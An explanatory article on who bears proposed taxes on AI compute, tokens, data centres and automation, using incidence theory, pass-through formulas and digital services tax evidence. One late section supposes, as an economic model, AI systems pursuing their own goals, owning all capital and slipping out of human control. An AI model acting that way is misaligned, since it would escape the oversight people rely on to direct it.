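# Who actually bears a tax on AI compute or automation

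## The proposed taxes, and the difference between paying a tax and bearing it

A tax on AI compute or automation is a tax on the chips, electricity, software or profits behind artificial intelligence, or on the use of machines in place of workers. The idea goes back at least to 2017, when Bill Gates proposed taxing robots. Gates and later supporters argued that robots would displace workers and shrink the tax base, according to ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), which opposes such taxes. By late 2026, members of the US Congress, state legislators, academics and some AI executives had proposed dozens of versions. Economists study these proposals with the tools they use for any other tax, and much of their analysis rests on the long-standing observation that the firm that sends the money to the government often isn't the one that ends up poorer.

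Suppose a data centre operator rents out 30 million AI chip-hours a year at $3 each, and the government starts taxing it ten cents per chip-hour. The operator owes $3 million a year. A few years later, it has raised its price by four cents. Its chip supplier, short of orders, has cut prices by the equivalent of two cents per chip-hour. The landlord has accepted a cheaper lease, worth one cent, and the staff have gone without raises worth another cent. The remaining two cents come out of the shareholders' profits.

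These numbers are invented, and they ignore any fall in hours rented. But each adjustment is ordinary, and together they account for the whole ten cents. The operator paid $3 million in tax. Its customers bore $1.2 million of that, the chip supplier $600,000, the landlord and the staff $300,000 each, and the operator's shareholders $600,000.

### Terms for the two kinds of payer

Statutory incidence refers to who must by law send the tax to the government. In the example, that is the operator, for all $3 million. Economic incidence, or the burden, refers to whose real income falls because of the tax once all prices and wages have adjusted. In the example, that is the five-way split. Metcalf and Fullerton, two economists who surveyed forty years of research on incidence, start from the difference between the two. In an extreme case from the Mercatus Center, a shop owes a $1 tax on each sale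 of butter and the shelf price rises by a full dollar, so the shopper bears the whole tax.

In the textbook model, who bears a tax doesn't depend on whether the law collects it from the buyer or the seller. If the operator has to send in the ten-cent tax, customers pay $3.04 and the operator keeps $2.94. If customers have to send it in instead, they are still willing to pay $3.04 in total, so the posted price drops to $2.94, and the operator keeps all of it.

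In practice, who legally pays a tax can affect who bears it. Benzarti (2024), in *Tax Incidence Anomalies*, reviews the evidence on consumption and labour taxes and finds a growing number of studies that show this. These studies aren't about AI, but they are a reason to treat the textbook result as a starting point and also look at the legal design of each tax.

In the textbook model, the split depends on how easily each party can do something else. Economists measure this with elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity supplied or demanded when the price changes by 1%. If a 1% rise in the price of chip-hours leads customers to rent 0.5% fewer, their elasticity of demand is 0.5 (leaving out the minus sign). Customers who can easily switch to another supplier or do without have a high elasticity, so the operator can't charge them much more. A landlord whose only prospective tenant is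 the data centre has a low elasticity of supply and is likely to accept a lower rent.

The other two terms concern what investors earn. A normal return is the lowest risk-adjusted return at which an investor will make an investment. If investors will put $1 billion into a data centre only when they expect $90 million a year from it, that $90 million is the normal return. Rent here means income above the minimum needed to attract the investment, work or resource that earns it, not payments on a lease. If the same data centre earns $140 million a year, $50 million of that is rent. Brookings' *How does rent sharing affect the progressivity of the corporate income tax* lists patents and monopoly among the sources of rent.

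The distinction matters because it determines whether prices will adjust. Suppose a tax takes $30 million a year from the data centre that earns $140 million. The investors keep $110 million, which is still more than they needed to justify building it, so they bear the whole tax. If the same tax takes $30 million from a data centre that earns only $90 million, they keep $60 million, which is too little. Nobody will build another one like it until computing becomes more expensive or chips, land or labour become cheaper, and any of these changes shifts part of the burden to somebody else.

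### Why a company cannot bear a tax

Michel writes in *Have We Learned Anything New About Who Pays the Corporate Tax?* that only people can pay taxes. Even when a company sends the payment, the tax is borne by owners who earn less, customers who pay more or workers who take home less. The data centre example therefore didn't trace the tax all the way to the people who bear it. The chip supplier is a company too, so its $600,000 loss has to fall on its own shareholders and engineers. A business customer that pays more for computing passes the cost to its shareholders, its staff or the people who buy from it.

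Tax Policy Center (2012) assigns 20% of the US corporate income tax to labour, 20% to the normal returns on all capital and 60% to shareholders' returns above normal. The share assigned to normal returns covers all capital, including businesses that don't owe the tax, because investors who leave the taxed companies move their money into other investments and push down returns there. These percentages are a modelling convention for a general tax on profits, and there's no reason to expect a tax on chips or tokens to divide the same way.

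The same person can belong to more than one of these categories. An accountant with a pension may use AI at work, buy services produced with it and own shares in the companies that make it. Toder (2025) therefore describes the purpose of incidence analysis as finding how households with different abilities to pay share the burden.

### The supply chain and the 34 options

AI reaches its users through a series of sales. A chip maker such as Nvidia sells processors, and utilities and landowners supply power and sites. A data centre operator combines these and sells computing time. A model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic uses that computing time to train and run models. A firm such as an insurer pays for access to a model to handle claims, and its customers buy insurance policies. Some companies do several of these things. Alphabet, for example, designs chips, runs data centres and develops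 the Gemini models.

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), published by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group at Vanderbilt University, is the fullest list of possible taxes. It contains ten taxes on data centres, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and products, four on automation and five general reforms, such as a higher corporate tax rate. The table groups some of these by the point in the chain where the tax is due.

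| Position in the chain | What it supplies | Taxes that fall due there |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Processors | Chip tariff or export fee; computer equipment tax |
| Power and land | Electricity, water, sites | Electricity tax; water fee; property tax |
| Data centre | Computing time | Gross receipts tax; facility fee; cloud computing tax |
| Model developer | Access to models | Token tax; AI revenue tax; windfall profits tax; levy paid in shares |
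| Firm using AI | Goods and services made with AI | Robot tax; layoff tax; displaced worker surcharge |
| Final customer | (buys the result) | Digital goods sales tax; value-added tax |

Under "Who pays", the catalogue lists employers for the automation taxes, and AI companies and enterprise users for the AI company and product taxes. These are the legal payers, who don't necessarily bear the tax. For example, the catalogue lists businesses, investors, wealthy individuals and heirs as the payers for the group that includes the value-added tax. But a value-added tax is a consumption tax, and governments that levy one generally expect shoppers to bear it through higher prices.

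Businesses can also pass a tax on through several sales, so a chip tariff may end up raising insurance premiums. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, consider AI developers, the firms that deploy AI and data centre owners as possible taxpayers. They advise lawmakers to choose by asking who should bear the economic burden, which tax is feasible to administer and what incentives the combination creates. The first question is the hard one because the law can determine only who sends the payment.

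### The main families of proposal

Most of the AI-specific proposals of late 2026 belong to one of six families, though the edges blur.

- A robot tax applies to owning, buying or using machines or software that do work people did, or removes a tax break for them. South Korea's so-called robot tax, the first policy to get that name, was of the second sort: a cut in a tax credit for investment in automation.
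- A compute tax applies to computing hardware, to computing operations or to a proxy for them. Ramzanali's computer equipment tax, which data centre operators would owe, is an example.
- A token tax applies to the units of text or other data that a model processes or produces. Mallory McMorrow, a state senator in Michigan, wants one on commercial uses of AI to pay for apprenticeships, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), and Representative Greg Casar of Texas has called for a federal one.
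- A data centre electricity tax uses power as the proxy for computing. Representative Andrea Salinas has introduced the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* in the House of Representatives, with a rate that Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, gives as one cent per kilowatt-hour; Virginia already has a similar tax, at 1.1 cents.
- An AI profit tax applies to the profits of firms that make or supply AI, or only to profits above a set return. A windfall profits tax is the usual example.
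- An equity tax takes company shares in place of cash. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, argue for one as a way to make the public a co-owner of AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders has a bill for a one-time levy of this kind.

The families of tax differ in what they discourage. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, point out that a compute tax on training discourages the training that makes models better, while a token tax falls on every use, productive or wasteful. They expect the costs of a token tax to spread across the economy because so many firms use AI to produce something else. Korinek (2026), in *Future tax policy*, similarly distinguishes AI sold as a final service from AI used as productive capital. The same token tax is a tax on consumption when a student asks a chatbot for a recipe, and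 a tax on a business input when the insurer uses AI to handle a claim.

A tax on a true windfall, by contrast, leaves the underlying investment intact, because a windfall is rent. But Gordon and Patel warn that windfalls are hard to capture in today's tax system and that substantial revenue may be years away. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI aren't profitable and so owe no federal corporate income tax. A tax on computing, electricity or tokens would raise money from those companies, or from their suppliers and customers, whether or not the AI companies made a profit.

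### Senator Wyden's data centre excise

One of the more developed federal proposals comes from Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee. The committee's Democratic staff published the *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* on 6 August 2026. It would end several tax breaks for new data centres, including the immediate write-off of equipment costs, and add an excise tax on data centre operators' gross receipts at "a low single-digit rate". At 3%, an operator with $100 million of sales would owe $3 million even in a year when it lost money.

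The legal payer is the operator, meaning the party that runs the facility and can sell its services, whether or not it owns the building. A company that runs a data centre purely for its own AI products makes no sales, so it has no receipts to tax. The staff therefore propose setting a minimum level of deemed receipts, equal to part of the cost of the assets, plus annual expenses such as wages and electricity, plus a profit markup. The tax would apply to actual or deemed receipts, whichever is greater. The minimum would apply to operators with, for example, more than $25 billion of data centre assets. It would also apply to any data centre that sells over half its services to a single customer that spends at least $2 billion a year on such services.

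The white paper also claims that the tax would mainly fall on "those causing the data center boom and most able to pay", because the largest technology companies account for so much of the investment. This treats the companies that legally pay the tax as the ones that bear it, without considering how prices might change. A wealthy company could absorb the tax, but whether it does depends on what its customers, suppliers and investors can do instead.

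The staff also describe demand for data centres as overwhelming. While capacity is short, operators already charge as much as customers will pay, so a new tax has to come out of their margins. But if the tax later leads them to build less, computing stays scarce for longer and they can charge more for it.

An exemption for older assets could push some of the burden onto customers. For all but the largest companies, the tax would exempt the share of a data centre's assets that dates from before 2024, so a site with $1 million of assets from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 would get a 20% reduction. Old and new data centres sell to the same customers. If the tax raises the market price of computing, owners of exempt capacity collect the higher price but owe no tax on that capacity, so customers lose more than the government collects from them through the tax.

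### Time, and the use of the money

Who bears each of these taxes depends on how long people have had to adjust. In the first months, contracts fix many prices and the buildings and chips are already in place, so most of the loss falls on the operator's shareholders. Over several years, contracts expire, customers switch and investors decide whether to build again. Fullerton and Metcalf's *Tax Incidence*, a 2002 handbook chapter, reviews models in which a tax on capital makes it accumulate more slowly and so changes future wages. Workers with less equipment usually produce and earn less, so part of the burden can fall on people who never dealt with the taxed firms. This assumes that the equipment makes workers more productive, and a machine that replaces them may have the opposite effect on their pay.

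Whether a household loses from the tax also depends on how the government uses the revenue. Suppose a tax adds $40 a year to what a household spends on goods and services made with AI. The household is $20 better off if the government uses the money to cut that household's payroll tax by $60, but $40 worse off if the money goes to somebody else. According to Ramzanali, about three-quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labour. So a tax on AI that replaced existing revenue could well replace a tax on wages.

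Wyden would spend the money on workers. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026), issued on 23 October, presents draft text for the excise and a bill to extend unemployment insurance and pay "Transition Wages" to people who retrain after losing a job to AI. A claims handler who lost her job to AI could gain more from these benefits than she lost through slightly higher prices caused by the tax.

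## How much of the tax reaches customers' prices

In the example of the ten-cent tax on chip-hours, customers paid four cents more. Economists call the rise in the buyer's price per dollar of tax the pass-through, which was 40% in that example. It is 100% when a seller adds the whole tax to its price and zero when the seller leaves its price unchanged.

Take a market where many companies sell AI tokens at $10 per million, and none is large enough to influence the price. The government starts taxing sellers $1 per million tokens. The buyers' price rises by some part of that dollar, and the amount sellers keep falls by the rest. Buyers react by using fewer tokens and sellers react by supplying fewer, and the price settles where the two cuts are the same size. If d is the elasticity of demand and s the elasticity of supply, the buyers' cut is proportional to d × pass-through, and the sellers'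 cut to s × (1 − pass-through). Setting the two equal gives:

pass-through = s / (s + d)

With a demand elasticity of 1 and a supply elasticity of 4, the pass-through of the $1 tax is 4/5, so the price rises from $10 to $10.80. Buyers pay 8% more and use 8% fewer tokens. Sellers keep $9.80, 2% less than before, and with an elasticity of 4 they supply 8% less. If the supply elasticity is only 0.25, the pass-through is 0.25/1.25, or 20%. The price then rises to $10.20, sellers keep $9.20, and the quantities bought and sold fall by 2%.

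The supply of compute is much less elastic while companies already own their chips than when they have to decide whether to replace them. The same tax could therefore raise prices by 20 cents per dollar of tax at first and by 80 cents a few years later.

### Sellers with market power

The formula assumes competition, but only a few companies sell the most capable models. A company with market power already charges more than its costs, and how much of a tax it passes on depends on how many customers it would lose at prices it has never charged.

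In a simple example, a monopolist spends $5 to produce each block of a million tokens and sells it for $10. It sells one million blocks a year and would lose 2% of its sales if it raised the price by 1%. More than one pattern of demand fits these facts. Demand could follow a straight line, so that each $1 increase reduces sales by another 200,000 blocks and nobody buys at $15. Or it could have a constant elasticity of 2, so that each 1% increase reduces the remaining sales by 2% and some customers keep buying at any price.

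A $1 tax raises the monopolist's cost to $6. With straight-line demand, its most profitable price is halfway between its cost and $15, so the price rises from $10 to $10.50. With a constant elasticity of 2, that price is always twice its cost, so it rises from $10 to $12.

| After the $1 tax | Straight-line demand | Constant elasticity of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | 50% | 200% |
| Blocks sold | 900,000 | 694,000 |
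| Tax collected | $900,000 | $694,000 |
| Fall in the monopolist's profit | $950,000 | $833,000 |
| Customers' loss | $475,000 | $1,667,000 |

The monopolist's profit falls even when it raises its price by twice the tax, because it sells so much less. Customers and the monopolist together lose more than the government collects, and the difference is called the excess burden. It is large here because the price was already double the cost of production, and the tax drives away more customers who would have paid that cost.

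Weyl and Fabinger (2012), in *Pass-through as an Economic Tool*, cover competition, monopoly and the cases in between with one formula. They describe a market by a number θ, which is 0 under perfect competition and 1 under monopoly. For n identical firms that each choose how much to sell, θ is 1/n. When firms sell different products, it depends on where customers go: if 70% of the sales that one firm loses by raising its price go to its rivals, θ is 0.3. In simplified notation, their result is:

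pass-through = 1 / [1 + (d − θ)/s + θc]

The new term, c, measures the curvature of demand. It is 1 when demand is linear and −1/d when demand has constant elasticity. The formula leaves out a term for changes in θ. That term usually raises the pass-through when products differ, because higher prices make customers compare each product more with buying nothing and less with its rivals.

If costs per token are constant, the middle term disappears. Four identical rivals would then pass on 80% of the tax with straight-line demand and 114% with a constant demand elasticity of 2. Both figures are much closer to 100% than the monopolist's 50% and 200%. In the straight-line case, each dollar raised by a small tax still costs customers and firms more than a dollar in total: 80 cents for customers and 40 cents for the four firms combined.

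AI services resemble several of these cases at once. Many companies can host the same open-weight model, which its developer has published for anybody to run. Their products are nearly identical, so θ should be close to zero, and they would probably pass on almost the whole tax once they had time to adjust their capacity. The leading closed models come from a few developers with distinct products, so the curvature of demand matters more. Weyl and Fabinger suggest that pass-through is higher for products whose value varies widely between buyers than for products that save every buyer about the same amount. Software that transcribes phone calls probably saves most call centres a similar sum per call. A general model that drafts contracts, fixes code and screens drug candidates is worth very different amounts to different buyers, so its developer would probably pass on more of the tax.

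Over several years, a tax on all the large developers would probably raise customers' prices by most of the tax, or even by more than the tax. The rise would be smaller while chips are scarce. Both predictions are guesses from theory. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) supports a token tax but says that economists still need to model its pass-through.

### From the AI bill to the final product

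Many buyers of tokens are businesses, which then have to decide whether to raise their own prices. Say an insurer has costs of $100 million a year and spends 5% of that, $5 million, on tokens. If tokens become 10% more expensive, its costs rise by $500,000, or 0.5%. If it passes on the full increase, a $1,000 policy goes up by $5. The increase is smaller if the insurer switches to a cheaper model or uses fewer tokens per claim. But for a software company that spends half its budget on tokens, the same 10% increase in token prices would raise costs by 5%.

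How much of the tax the insurer can pass on also depends on how much its competitors use AI. If they all use it about equally, their costs rise by similar amounts and they can raise premiums together. An insurer that relies on AI far more than the others can't raise its premiums much without losing customers, so its owners bear more of the tax. ITIF expects higher costs to discourage AI adoption mostly among smaller firms, which have fewer resources.

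A tax on revenue can also apply several times to the same work. Under a 3% tax on every sale, for example, a model developer that sells $100 of tokens to a software maker adds $3 of tax. The software maker adds $100 of its own work and 3% tax on the $203 total, so it charges a consultancy $209.09. The consultancy adds another $100 of work and 3% tax on the new total, so its client pays $318.36, including $18.36 of tax. A single company that did all three jobs would charge $309, including $9 of tax.

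The Tax Foundation, a US research group that opposes digital services taxes, calls this "tax pyramiding". Pyramiding gives companies a reason to merge with their suppliers even when merging doesn't lower production costs, and it puts specialised firms at a disadvantage against companies that do everything themselves.

A value-added tax avoids the problem by letting each business subtract the tax it has paid to its suppliers. At 3%, the software maker would charge $6 on its $200 sale and subtract the $3 it paid to the developer. The consultancy would charge $9 on its $300 sale and subtract $6. The government collects $9 in total, however many companies are in the chain. In the International Monetary Fund working paper *Taxing Cross-Border Services*, Hebous, Crowley and colleagues (2026) judge a value-added tax the least distorting of the taxes they compare.

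### How companies responded to digital services taxes

The closest measured evidence comes from digital services taxes, which apply to the revenue that large internet companies earn from users or customers in a country. The UK charges 2% on the revenue of social media platforms, search engines and online marketplaces (Bunn, *Who will Ultimately Pay the Digital Services Tax in the UK?*). France charges 3% to companies with revenue of at least €750 million worldwide and €25 million in France (EconoFact, *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes*). Like many of the proposed AI taxes, these have low rates, apply to a few very large sellers and are due even when the seller makes no profit.

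Companies often passed digital services taxes on openly. Google has added a 2% surcharge to UK advertising bills since November 2020, according to the wiki page *Digital Services Taxes and Their Incidence*. Michel notes in *Foreign Digital Services Taxes Are Bad, but the Alternatives Are Worse* that Google's surcharges in other countries also closely match the tax rates. Amazon raised the fees it charges independent sellers in France and said in a statement reported by Tax Notes that many of them might have to pass the tax on to consumers. Reevely reports in *Who pays the DST when you buy on Amazon Marketplace?* that Amazon also charged Canadian sellers a 3% fee to offset Canada's tax. One of those sellers, Peter Moon, estimated that his company's monthly payments would cover another employee's wages.

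These surcharges have little effect on the price of any one product because they apply to Amazon's fees rather than to the product's price. If Amazon's fees on a £50 lamp come to £10, a 2% surcharge adds 20 pence, or 0.4% of the price. But this can matter to sellers with thin margins. Neale (2026), writing for a company that sells software to online merchants, described Amazon's March 2026 increase in the surcharge in the UK, France, Italy and Spain as another squeeze on such sellers.

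A company that adds a tax surcharge to its bills may put off a price increase it would otherwise have made, so the surcharge doesn't prove that customers bear the tax. *Navigating the Amazon* (Langenmayr and Muddasani, 2026) therefore examines both Amazon's fees and the prices that consumers paid. It finds that Amazon raised its fees by roughly the amount of the tax in most countries. An earlier version (Muddasani and Langenmayr, 2025) estimated that the fees rose by only about half the tax on average, so the exact share Amazon passes on is uncertain. Both versions found that sellers passed most of the fee increase on to consumers.

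*Incidence of Platform Fees* (Tsai, 2021) found a lower pass-through from sellers to consumers. It compared products affected by two increases in Amazon's fees with products that weren't, and estimated that sellers passed on about 45% of the increases. One likely reason is that these increases applied to only some products. A seller can't easily raise its price when its fees go up but a competitor's don't, whereas a tax on all of Amazon's fees affects every seller on the site.

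A tax on every large AI model developer would give customers little reason to switch between them, so developers could raise prices. A tax that misses close substitutes, such as some foreign AI services, would be harder to pass on to customers.

Two other pieces of evidence are less direct. Hebous and colleagues found that countries with digital services taxes imported fewer digital services afterwards, as one would expect if prices rose. According to the Tax Foundation, Netflix raised its Australian prices by more than 10% after Australia applied a 10% consumption tax to digital downloads in 2017. That would be a pass-through above 100% if the tax caused the whole increase, but Netflix may have wanted to raise its prices anyway.

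Michel thinks the evidence increasingly points to consumers bearing most of the cost of digital services taxes. He thinks there is probably some truth in the opposing view, that these taxes mostly reduce the rents of large multinational firms and so fall on their owners.

Amazon's response also gave it a price advantage over independent sellers in the UK, as ITPro's *Amazon looks set to dodge UK Digital Services Tax* noted. Those sellers paid 2% more in fees, while Amazon paid no such fee on goods it sold itself. An AI developer that sells both a coding assistant and access to the underlying model could gain a similar advantage over software makers that build rival assistants on its model.

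### The Casar bill

Representative Greg Casar introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in the House on 6 August. Under the bill, a company would owe the larger of two taxes. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, an unofficial summary, gives the starting rates as 2% of the fair market value of the tokens a company's models process, and 3% of what it receives for AI services, including certain dealings with related companies. Some research and nonprofit uses are exempt. Casar said in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax* that he chose the larger tax to stop companies from escaping it by redefining a token.

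At these rates, the token measure applies only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the company's revenue from AI. A developer that sells $1 billion of tokens at their market value would owe $30 million, because the revenue measure gives $30 million and the token measure only $20 million. If it also gave free users tokens worth another $1 billion, the token measure would rise to $40 million and would apply instead. The bill therefore amounts to a 3% revenue tax for most paid AI services and becomes a token tax mainly for companies that give a lot of AI away.

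A monopolist passes on less of a percentage tax than of a fixed tax per token, because the percentage tax also takes a share of any price increase. For the monopolist with costs of $5 and a price of $10, a 3% revenue tax would raise the price to about $10.08 with straight-line demand. The tax is 30 cents, so about a quarter of it is passed on, compared with 50% of the fixed $1 tax. With a constant elasticity of 2, the price would rise to $10.31 and the tax is 31 cents, so 100% is passed on, compared with 200% of the fixed tax. If the insurer's token prices rose by the full 3%, its costs would rise by 0.15%, or $1.50 on a $1,000 policy.

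The rates apply while unemployment, counting people who have given up looking for work, is at or below 5%. They increase by formula when unemployment rises. All the revenue would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would make grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits for jobs in 17 areas, such as housing and child care. The jobs would be full-time, with health coverage and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave.

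Under a separate rule for open-weight models, a company that uses one to reduce workforce costs pays the tax, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). An insurer that ran an open-weight model on its own computers to replace claims handlers would be the legal payer.

In *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, Casar (2026) wrote that Congress should levy the tax on "AI providers, not consumers" and charge more for AI used by big corporations. He also wanted to make AI less attractive compared with workers, whose wages are subject to payroll tax, and called slower adoption "a feature as much as a bug". These aims conflict. An employer choosing between AI and a claims handler looks at the price of AI. If developers absorb the tax, that price stays the same and the employer has no new reason to keep the claims handler. The tax can affect the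 choice only to the extent that developers pass it on, and then employers and their customers bear part of it.

Casar also responded in the interview to the argument that taxing a business input is less efficient than raising the corporate tax. He said AI use would grow along with unemployment, while corporate profits might have nothing to do with AI. That is a reason to expect the tax to raise revenue when displaced workers need it, but it doesn't answer the economists' objection about efficiency.

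### Taxing only final use

Irwin and colleagues would charge a token tax at the point of sale, as a percentage of the customer's bill. The revenue would go to the country where people use the AI, so countries without large data centres could also collect it. The tax would apply only to final consumption, not to AI that one business sells to another.

They present the token tax as a kind of robot tax, which is meant to stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers. But with business use exempt, the insurer would pay no tax on the AI that replaces its claims handlers. Such a tax could raise revenue from people who use AI at home, but it wouldn't change how much AI costs employers relative to workers.

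The exemption comes from Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. They class taxes on tokens, digital services and robot services as consumption taxes if businesses are exempt, and compute taxes and robot taxes as taxes on productive equipment. As long as people are the main consumers of what the economy produces, they would tax final use and generally avoid taxing the equipment. A shorter version, *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), compares a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. A note on that article discloses that Korinek holds an unpaid position on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis.

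Their argument relies on production efficiency, a result that the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. They showed that under certain conditions a government shouldn't raise revenue in ways that stop businesses from producing things as cheaply as possible. Suppose the insurer can process a claim with $10 of tokens or with $10.50 of older software. A 10% tax on tokens raises the cost of the AI method to $11, so the insurer uses the older software. The government collects nothing, and each claim uses 50 cents more of labour, equipment and electricity than necessary. A tax on insurance policies would raise revenue without affecting that choice.

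The result assumes that the government can freely tax what consumers buy and tax away any pure profits. Korinek and Lockwood also accept an exception from Korinek's work with Joseph Stiglitz. When redistributing income is costly, a tax on technology that replaces workers can be worth some lost efficiency, because it pushes innovation towards technology that makes workers more productive. They think this stops working once labour has lost most of its economic value.

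### Who bears a consumption tax

Korinek and Lockwood expect broad consumption taxes to become the main source of revenue as labour's share of income falls. A government can't collect more from wages than people earn in wages, and high rates lead people to work less. In their model, a labour tax can raise at most a share L / (1 + eL) of the economy's output, where L is labour's share of output and e measures how strongly people change their hours in response to pay. If e is 0.5, the maximum is about 46% when labour's share is 60% and about 18% when it is 20%.

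A consumption tax also reaches people who live on wealth. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant consumption tax at rate t is equivalent to a tax of t/(1 + t) on both wages and the wealth people already own when it begins. A 25% consumption tax is therefore equivalent to a 20% tax on both. A worker who earns $50,000 and spends all of it pays $10,000 in tax and gets $40,000 worth of goods, the same as with a 20% tax on wages. A retiree with $500,000 in savings can buy $400,000 worth of goods. Both can buy 20% less than without the tax, whether it raises prices or lowers wages and asset values.

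A consumption tax doesn't reduce the reward for new saving. At a 25% rate, someone with $125 can buy goods that cost $100 before tax. If she instead invests the money at 4% for a year, she has $130, enough for goods that cost $104 before tax, so she still gets 4% more by waiting. A tax on investment income would reduce that return, and people might save less. The burden of a consumption tax therefore falls on workers and on people who already hold wealth, not on the normal return on new investment.

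This applies to a tax on nearly everything people buy. A tax on chatbots alone would fall on their users, some of whom would switch to untaxed products. For today's economy, Korinek and Lockwood therefore recommend taxing most goods at the same rate. They see more reason for different rates once labour matters less, and suggest that governments might then tax easily monitored digital services more heavily than goods prone to black-market sales.

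Korinek and Lockwood estimate that replacing all US taxes with a single consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5%, compared with about 31% for a single tax on personal income. They acknowledge the criticism that consumption taxes fall more heavily on the poor. One remedy they mention is a tax on each household's income minus its net saving, with higher rates for households that spend more.

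*Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (Weinzierl 2025) agrees that consumption taxes will probably grow but argues that the change would be less dramatic than Korinek and Lockwood suggest. Most rich countries already have value-added taxes. In the US, many forms of saving are tax-deductible, so for most households the income tax already works much like a progressive consumption tax. Weinzierl worries more about people who lose their careers. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, everyone receives the same cash payment, and he doubts this would be enough. He suggests using the revenue to subsidise work, including work that people find meaningful but that pays little today.

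### When AI systems reinvest what they produce

A consumption tax raises money only when people consume. In Korinek and Lockwood's hypothetical second stage, AI systems produce most of the economy's output and use a growing share of it to build more data centres, power plants and other equipment. This could happen because a few owners already have more than they care to spend, or because the AI systems pursue goals of their own. In either case, consumers would buy little of the output, so a consumption tax would cover little of it.

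Korinek and Lockwood model a single AI entity that owns all the capital. Each year, it spends some of its resources on its own goals, which the government can't tax and do nothing for people. The government takes a share of what remains and gives it to people to live on, and the rest becomes next year's capital. A higher tax means more consumption now but less capital to tax later, so they compare taxing the entity to harvesting a growing tree.

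In the simplest version, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% a year. If $100 trillion remains after the AI entity's own spending, people receive $4 trillion and $96 trillion carries over. The best rate rises to about 11% if people are less willing to postpone consumption in return for growth and capital grows by 20% a year before tax. In this second stage, compute taxes and robot taxes become main sources of revenue. Among humans, the tax hurts people in later years, who inherit less capital to draw on. The AI entity also loses resources, but the model gives its interests no weight.

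If people still control the AI in this future, Weinzierl sees little difficulty in taxing capital. Governments already do so, losing some investment would matter little amid such abundance, and taxing the owners could help the public accept the economic system as legitimate. But he asks why an AI that people no longer control would allow them to tax it.

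## When chip makers and power suppliers absorb the tax

In the opening example, the chip supplier bore two of the ten cents because it cut its price when orders fell. Economists call it backward shifting when a tax on using something lowers the price that suppliers of its inputs receive. The price falls most when suppliers can't easily change how much they produce.

Suppose a company has one million AI chips to sell this year and can't make more. Buyers will take them all at $40,000 each, but some would drop out at any higher price. The government then taxes buyers $4,000 per chip. If the company keeps its price, each chip costs buyers $44,000 and some chips go unsold. To sell them all, it has to cut the price to $36,000. Buyers still pay $40,000 per chip, including the tax, the same million chips go into data centres, and the company loses the $4 billion that the government collects. In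 the competitive formula, the supply elasticity is zero, so the pass-through is zero too.

The chip maker may then shift part of its loss to its own suppliers. Nvidia designs chips, but it pays TSMC to manufacture them and buys memory from other firms. If a shortage of memory limits the number of systems that can be built, memory makers can charge far more than their costs. A fall in demand for systems reduces this extra profit, which economists call rent. The firms that make the metal racks have little rent to lose, and they would make something else if the price of racks dropped.

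### Shortages that last months and shortages that last years

Over a few months, the number of chips is nearly fixed, because factories are already running at capacity and new ones take years to build. Nvidia has also committed to buying components far in advance, and Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts these commitments at $390 billion. Because it has already promised to buy the parts, Nvidia would probably keep making and selling chips even if a tax lowered their price.

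Supply can change a great deal over several years. Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that Nvidia has supply agreements through the end of the decade and expects revenue to grow by about 75% in its next fiscal year. Even if all its prices rose by 15%, meeting that forecast would mean selling about 52% more. A tax that made chips less profitable could lead Nvidia and its suppliers to plan fewer factories for the 2030s, which would raise chip prices later.

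Connections to the electricity grid are another limit, and they can also take years to build. If there is enough power for only 800,000 chips, a tax on computing lowers what operators will pay for sites that already have a connection. The owners of those sites bear much of the loss, and the price of chips may hardly change.

### Goolsbee's study of investment tax credits

No country has taxed AI chips widely enough or long enough for economists to measure how chip prices respond. The closest evidence comes from subsidies for buying equipment. If equipment makers can't increase production quickly, a subsidy lets them charge more, just as a tax forces them to accept less.

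In *Investment Tax Incentives, Prices, and the Supply of Capital Goods*, Goolsbee (1998) examined how US equipment prices changed with investment tax incentives between 1959 and 1988. He estimated that a 10% investment tax credit raised equipment prices by 3.5% to 7%. On a $100,000 machine, the buyer received a credit of roughly $10,000 but paid the manufacturer $3,500 to $7,000 more. The effect lasted several years and was largest for equipment with long order backlogs or little competition from imports. The wages of workers who made the equipment also rose.

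Goolsbee put the short-run elasticity of supply at about 1 and the elasticity of demand above 1. In a competitive market, these elasticities imply that manufacturers receive more than half of a subsidy, or bear more than half of a tax, until they can adjust capacity.

Later research found weaker effects. Whelan's *Tax Incentives, Supply Shocks and Equipment Prices* (2000) shows that changes in tax incentives coincided with changes in equipment makers' input costs, and finds no relationship between the incentives and equipment prices after controlling for those costs. Revised price data and additional years have also reduced the effect Goolsbee estimated. For most equipment, manufacturers seem able to meet extra demand without charging much more.

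Temporary incentives pose another difficulty. House and Shapiro point out in *Temporary Investment Tax Incentives* that buyers of something long-lived, such as a building, lose little by buying a year earlier or later. They therefore rush to use a temporary subsidy, and the asset's value has to rise by the full subsidy however easily suppliers can expand. Similarly, if the government taxed new data centre buildings for only one year, most buyers would wait unless builders absorbed the tax. Buyers of chips would lose much more by waiting, because chips become outdated within a few years.

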